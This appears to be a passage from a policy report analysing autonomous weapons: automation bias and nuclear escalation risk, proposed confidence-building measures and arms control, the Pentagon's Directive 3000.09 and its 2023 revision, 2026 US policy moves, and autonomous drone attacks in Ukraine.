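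Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* summarised Scharre's remedy as always keeping humans in the loop. The minimum standard he proposed in 2024 is less strict, because a commander can meet it before launch. That year he also suggested limits on area and duration, which would cap the damage from a faulty weapon but would not let anyone stop it sooner.

### Overconfidence and nuclear weapons

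Fast conventional weapons could also make nuclear war more likely. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued that machine speed and excessive trust in automation raise the risk of unintended escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz found plausible arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them.

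Leaders who fear a sudden conventional defeat may give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as sensors report an attack. On the other hand, nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, and their militaries want to keep control of their weapons. Software that detected missiles sooner might also give leaders more time to think.

Horowitz expects the risk to change as people gain experience with AI. At first they may trust it too much and stop looking for errors, a tendency known as automation bias. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. Eventually their trust should match what the technology can do.

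He considers the first stage the most dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. A future officer who trusted the software more might believe such a warning. This part of the theory has some experimental support. Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not report and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

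In his 2019 article, Horowitz suggested that leaders who did not understand their new weapons might become cautious, but in the 2026 article he stressed that people who lack experience with AI tend to be overconfident. Both reactions are possible, and the danger in a crisis depends largely on which one prevails.

He also expects a state to take fewer risks with AI if it is confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does.

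Some researchers have studied these questions through experiments and simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put advanced AI models in charge of decisions in simulated nuclear crises. It also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. Such a threat might deter an enemy, but it would be harder to withdraw. These methods can test parts of the theory, but not how governments would behave with real weapons.

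### The measures proposed in 2021

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre described a range of remedies as ideas for further study but did not specifically endorse any of them.

| Measure | What states would do | Costs and limits the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | Bring together academics or military officers from rival states to discuss AI and ask about each other's systems | Academics cannot commit their governments, and military talks are hardest when trust is low |
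| Testing standards | Agree on good practice for testing military AI, or publish their procedures | Nobody can enforce the standards, and better testing could make an adversary's weapons more effective |
| Marking | Use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is | States could send false signals, and observers could misunderstand true ones |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes | States may fear that staying away would weaken a territorial claim |
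| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules for encounters, share information about deployments and possibly open a hotline | States may break the rules when they have enough to gain |

Better testing might make an adversary's weapons less likely to start a war by accident, but it would also make them more useful in a deliberate war, and governments have to decide which they fear more. Horowitz and Scharre suggested sharing general procedures while keeping technical methods secret. That would give an adversary less help, but it would also do less to prevent accidents. In 2026 Horowitz hoped for an AI equivalent of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which make the weapons safer without making them more effective, but he acknowledged that it was unclear how this could work.

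The incidents agreement is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, share information about naval movements and consult regularly. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that people regarded it as a success. Five years later, Horowitz judged that it had only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

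Later agreements elsewhere have had mixed results. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents at sea and in the air continued. Indian and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 2020 despite earlier agreements, but they generally followed the agreements' rule against using firearms. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths.

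### Two vessels in disputed waters

The 2021 report suggests that states could adopt a "shoot-second posture" by programming autonomous systems to fire only if fired upon. For example, two rival states could each send an armed, uncrewed vessel that follows this rule to patrol waters that both claim.

If the software on both vessels interprets events correctly, neither fires. One vessel might cut across the other's path or jam its radio, but the rule does not allow the other to fire in response. The rule also gives each government less reason to strike first, because it knows that its vessel is safe as long as the vessel holds its fire. The side that waits could lose its vessel to a surprise attack, but governments can accept that risk more easily when nobody is on board.

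Suppose the first vessel launches a signal flare and the second vessel's software mistakes the flash for gunfire. The second vessel shoots, and the first, now under attack, shoots back. Neither has broken its programmed rule, and each government has records that seem to show the other side firing first.

A human officer might have waited and asked by radio what the flash was. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that people understand an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas the AI of 2021 did not. Newer AI models can interpret such an order, but that does not make them reliable at identifying a flash at sea.

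Even rare errors become more likely to cause a clash as encounters increase. If autonomous vessels met in pairs 1,000 times a year, and each vessel misread one encounter in 10,000, there would be 2,000 opportunities for error. The chance of at least one exchange of fire in a year would be about 18 percent, assuming the errors were independent. They might not be if the vessels used the same software, because one confusing signal could cause many of them to fire.

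An incidents agreement could help by banning flares near other vessels and requiring notice of patrols. If vessels exchanged fire by mistake, a hotline would let the governments explain the mistake before they sent more ships, but it could not stop an exchange that lasted only seconds. To stop one that fast, states would need a further rule, such as requiring a vessel under fire to retreat and wait for human orders.

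### The case for preventive arms control

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer see similar dangers but favour preventive arms control, which restricts weapons before armies deploy them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they argued that autonomous weapons would spread and lead to an arms race, unstable crises and escalation. They had already presented these risks as a reason for such controls in *Speed kills!* (2016).

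The encounter between the two vessels helps explain the appeal of this approach. Rules of conduct leave the fast weapons in place and rely on software to interpret each event correctly. Requiring a human to approve every shot would slow the exchange itself. It would also cover situations nobody had foreseen, whereas negotiators can write detailed rules only for encounters they can imagine.

Horowitz could reply that the same dangers would make states unlikely to keep such a treaty. If speed decides battles, a state that cheats gains a large advantage. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes him saying that limits would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". A treaty might also last through years of peace but collapse in the first days of a war, when armies would switch to autonomous modes they had barely tested. Confidence-building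 measures require less of states, because even those that distrust each other want to avoid an accidental war.

This reply identifies a serious weakness in a treaty, but it does not show that Horowitz's alternative would work when it is most needed. He wrote in 2026 that an incidents agreement would work best in peacetime, yet the pressure to strike first is greatest in a crisis. He also expects the states least confident that they could retaliate to be less willing to promise human control over nuclear launches.

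States could pursue both confidence-building measures and arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972, when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the first limits on their nuclear arsenals. Horowitz and Scharre called arms control for military AI a subject worth exploring but left it outside the scope of their 2021 report.

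## The Pentagon's directive and autonomous weapons in use

Directive 3000.09 is the fullest trial so far of regulating autonomous weapons without banning them. When the Pentagon issued it in November 2012, no other country had published so detailed a policy. The directive has been in force under three presidents, but the Pentagon has disclosed very little about how it applies it, so its record offers only limited evidence of whether a military can restrain itself by its own rules.

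### How a weapon gets approved

The last confirmed version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed vehicles. Every weapon it covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and undergo testing, but only some need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials.

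Officials reviewing a small drone that flies to an area a commander has marked and attacks any tank it finds there first have to decide whether it is autonomous. It is, because the directive does not count a general class such as tanks as a specific group of targets. The directive does count a particular formation of tanks, so the drone would be semi-autonomous if an operator had chosen a formation for it to attack.

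Officials then check the exemptions. A weapon needs no senior review if it is:

1. semi-autonomous, with no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously;
2. a human-supervised defence that protects a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft from sudden or massed attack, and fires only at equipment;
3. a human-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
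4. an autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

The drone fits none of these because it hunts tanks instead of defending something. It needs two approvals, one before formal development and another before operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
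| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, training and doctrine have proved adequate for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
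| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The testing rules also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and for ways an adaptive enemy could defeat the weapon. After software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. If engineers reprogrammed the drone to attack soldiers instead of tanks, it would normally need both approvals again.

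The directive also requires the drone to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. This requirement resembles the limits on area and duration that Scharre proposed in 2024, but the directive sets no maximum for either.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate testing rules, but officials outside the programme use the review to check that the tests were good enough. A waiver would therefore leave that judgment largely to the people who want the weapon.

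### What changed in 2023

Horowitz directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the department revised the directive in January 2023. That office receives requests for senior review. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

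The new text kept the standard of human judgment, the two approvals and the waiver. It added a flowchart to show which weapons need review and a working group to prepare the papers for senior officials. It also applied the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, Scharre said that the 2012 version had told officials to get approval without telling them how. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead.

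Horowitz's description is a fair account of the procedure but less so of the exemptions, which the revision widened. The 2012 directive already exempted human-supervised missile defences. The revision extended that exemption to networked defences whose weapon is located away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon could keep firing after it lost contact with its supervisor.

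The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was also new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them even though no one had sought senior approval for the cannon. Kallenborn noted that the exemption allows only equipment as a target, but tanks usually have people inside.

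According to a Lawfare article defending the revision, some leaders in the department had read the 2012 text as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. This is some of the best public evidence that the directive ever restrained anyone, and the revision was meant to correct that reading.

### The critics and the Pentagon's replies

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the new text together. They welcomed some changes, such as the requirement that a weapon stay within an intended area, but judged the policy inadequate. They objected to the waiver and to the secrecy around reviews, and pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has used armed drones. They are right about the CIA, but closing that gap would take a law or a presidential order rather than a Pentagon directive.

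The reviewers also complained that neither version explains what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), had already addressed this, calling "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable in instructions for engineers who work on everything from torpedoes to aircraft, but it makes the directive a weak restraint, since an outsider would struggle to tell when anyone had broken it.

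Part of the dispute was over the word "control", which the revision removed from several passages. Human Rights Watch argued that control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. At a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that the word had caused confusion about how control differed from judgment.

Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only attacks on the wrong target, not other accidental harm. The official said the aim had been to broaden the definition. Its text partly supports him, because it includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

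The directive is stricter on weapons that target people than on weapons that target equipment. None of its exemptions for autonomous weapons covers systems that attack people, so an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would need both senior approvals. But officials may grant those approvals, and the deputy secretary may waive the review. Human Rights Watch and Scharre both want an outright prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

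### Reviews that the public cannot see

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required senior review. When campaigners asked again at the 2023 briefing, the official would not comment on individual weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic concluded at the time that the review had apparently never been used. By March 2026 senior officials had still not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

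No weapon has been publicly confirmed to have passed the review, failed it or received a waiver. Breaking Defense suggested in 2023 that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived the review. Programmes could also have stayed in early research, which Horowitz said the directive does not cover, or their weapons could have been classed as semi-autonomous. That label depends partly on how crews intend to use a weapon, as with the homing missiles Scharre and Horowitz discussed in 2015.

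The lack of refusals could mean that the rules work, since engineers may drop a bad design early if they know that senior officials will examine it. It could equally mean that the rules rarely affect anyone. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without information about the reviews.

Congress requires the defence secretary to report to it each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A later provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires notice to Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long the waiver should last. It may include a classified annex, so legislators could learn much that the public does not.

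### The order to rewrite the directive

Until 2026, the Pentagon felt little urgency to field the weapons the directive governed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and accountable commanders.

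The deadline fell on 3 September. No reliable public account shows whether the Pentagon issued a new version or missed the date, so the directive's status is uncertain. The law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so those committees may know more.

The standard of human judgment seems to have remained in force at least until the summer, despite the January memo that Human Rights Watch thought had removed it. The Congressional Research Service still described it as a requirement on 26 March. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June, a defence official went further, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and Horowitz had tried to correct the same misunderstanding a year earlier. If officials describe the policy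 as stricter than it is, the public will find it harder to notice when someone loosens it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned that a rushed rewrite of the policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he added that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first.

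The directive protects more than reliability, though commanders have good reason to want weapons that hit their intended targets. A commander could still assign too large an area or too broad a class of targets to a weapon that works exactly as designed.

Spending may matter as much as the wording of the directive. The Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* warned that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

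The Pentagon proposed cutting its independent testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2023 directive relies on that office to set standards for realistic tests and to judge whether weapons meet them. The same rules would restrain the military less if there were many more weapons and far fewer testers.

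The government has also challenged limits set by suppliers. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. In his June memorandum, Trump then directed agencies to ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Limits on autonomous weapons therefore depend more on the government's own rules.

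These events weaken, but do not refute, the claim that internal rules restrain a military under pressure. The main requirements lasted more than a decade, and no one has shown that an American weapon bypassed them. But the executive branch wrote the directive and can rewrite it, waive the review or cut the staff who carry it out.

### The Senate bill and the new command

Some senators want to put the main requirements into law, so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill and voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The rules would write the existing review process into law and require appropriate levels of human judgment. They would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

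The committee tried to specify what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and the weapon would need a fail-safe that allowed manual control. Read strictly, these requirements go beyond the 2023 directive, which permits weapons that nobody can call back after launch. They could also be hard to apply to a drone whose radio link is jammed.

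The bill would require records of the data and logic behind each weapon's choice of targets, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators work out what a drone had detected, if the data survived the attack. They would also give Congress firmer evidence than the Pentagon's assurances, though they would not let a foreign rival check American compliance.

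The committee endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It did not propose to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans into law, although he and Kahn later objected to the Senate provisions.

The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would address a different gap, because the 2023 text covers weapons but not separate software that suggests targets to a commander. NOTUS noted that military use of AI to identify targets came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled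 it a military facility.

The full Senate had not yet voted on the Senate provisions as of the last confirmed reports, from the summer, and there is no confirmation that they have become law. The same draft called for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon has since moved ahead with its own.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and that each service will set up a component command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating.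 Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no legislation came.

The command's mission covers uncrewed systems in general, many of which people can pilot remotely, so despite its name, the command does not show that the United States is about to let weapons choose their own targets. But it is a powerful headquarters whose task is to build such systems quickly and cheaply, and the officials who review autonomous weapons would have to be willing to slow it down.

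### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia already face the pressure that American planners are preparing for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz described two attacks in an opinion article that draws on news reports. In the first, near Bakhmut in about 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian-made drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. He thought they were probably the first people killed in a fully autonomous drone attack.

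The evidence that no person chose the targets comes largely from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified them. He described launching the drones knowing that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. As a manufacturer, he has reason to advertise what his product can do. But if he was right, the attack relied on the area containing only enemy fighters, since nothing in his description suggests that the drones could recognise a civilian or a surrendering soldier.

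The second attack was the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026. The operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The immediate cause seems to have been a navigation failure, and there is no sign that the software selected the victims.

US policy might not treat such a drone as autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that its operators had selected a category of target, but if they chose the tanks at that particular station, the drone would arguably be semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive and so exempt from senior review. It would still have needed realistic testing, the safeguard most relevant to a drone that flies into a building. Castellanos-Jankiewicz called the guidance system experimental.

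The directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, so neither attack tests it directly. But both show that armies in a major war will use autonomous weapons before anyone has agreed on rules for them and while the technology is still experimental.

They also complicate Scharre's proposal to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons before their use spreads. If the account of Bakhmut is accurate, an army used such a weapon against people around the time he published the idea. A ban would then not be fully preventive, unlike the ban on blinding lasers. It could still stop a rare practice from becoming routine, and anti-personnel mines were banned even after armies had laid millions of them.

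The ban would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its target was fuel tanks. Scharre's minimum standard of human involvement might have applied. To meet it, whoever authorised the attack would have had to know that civilians might be sheltering nearby and that the drone might not reach the tanks.
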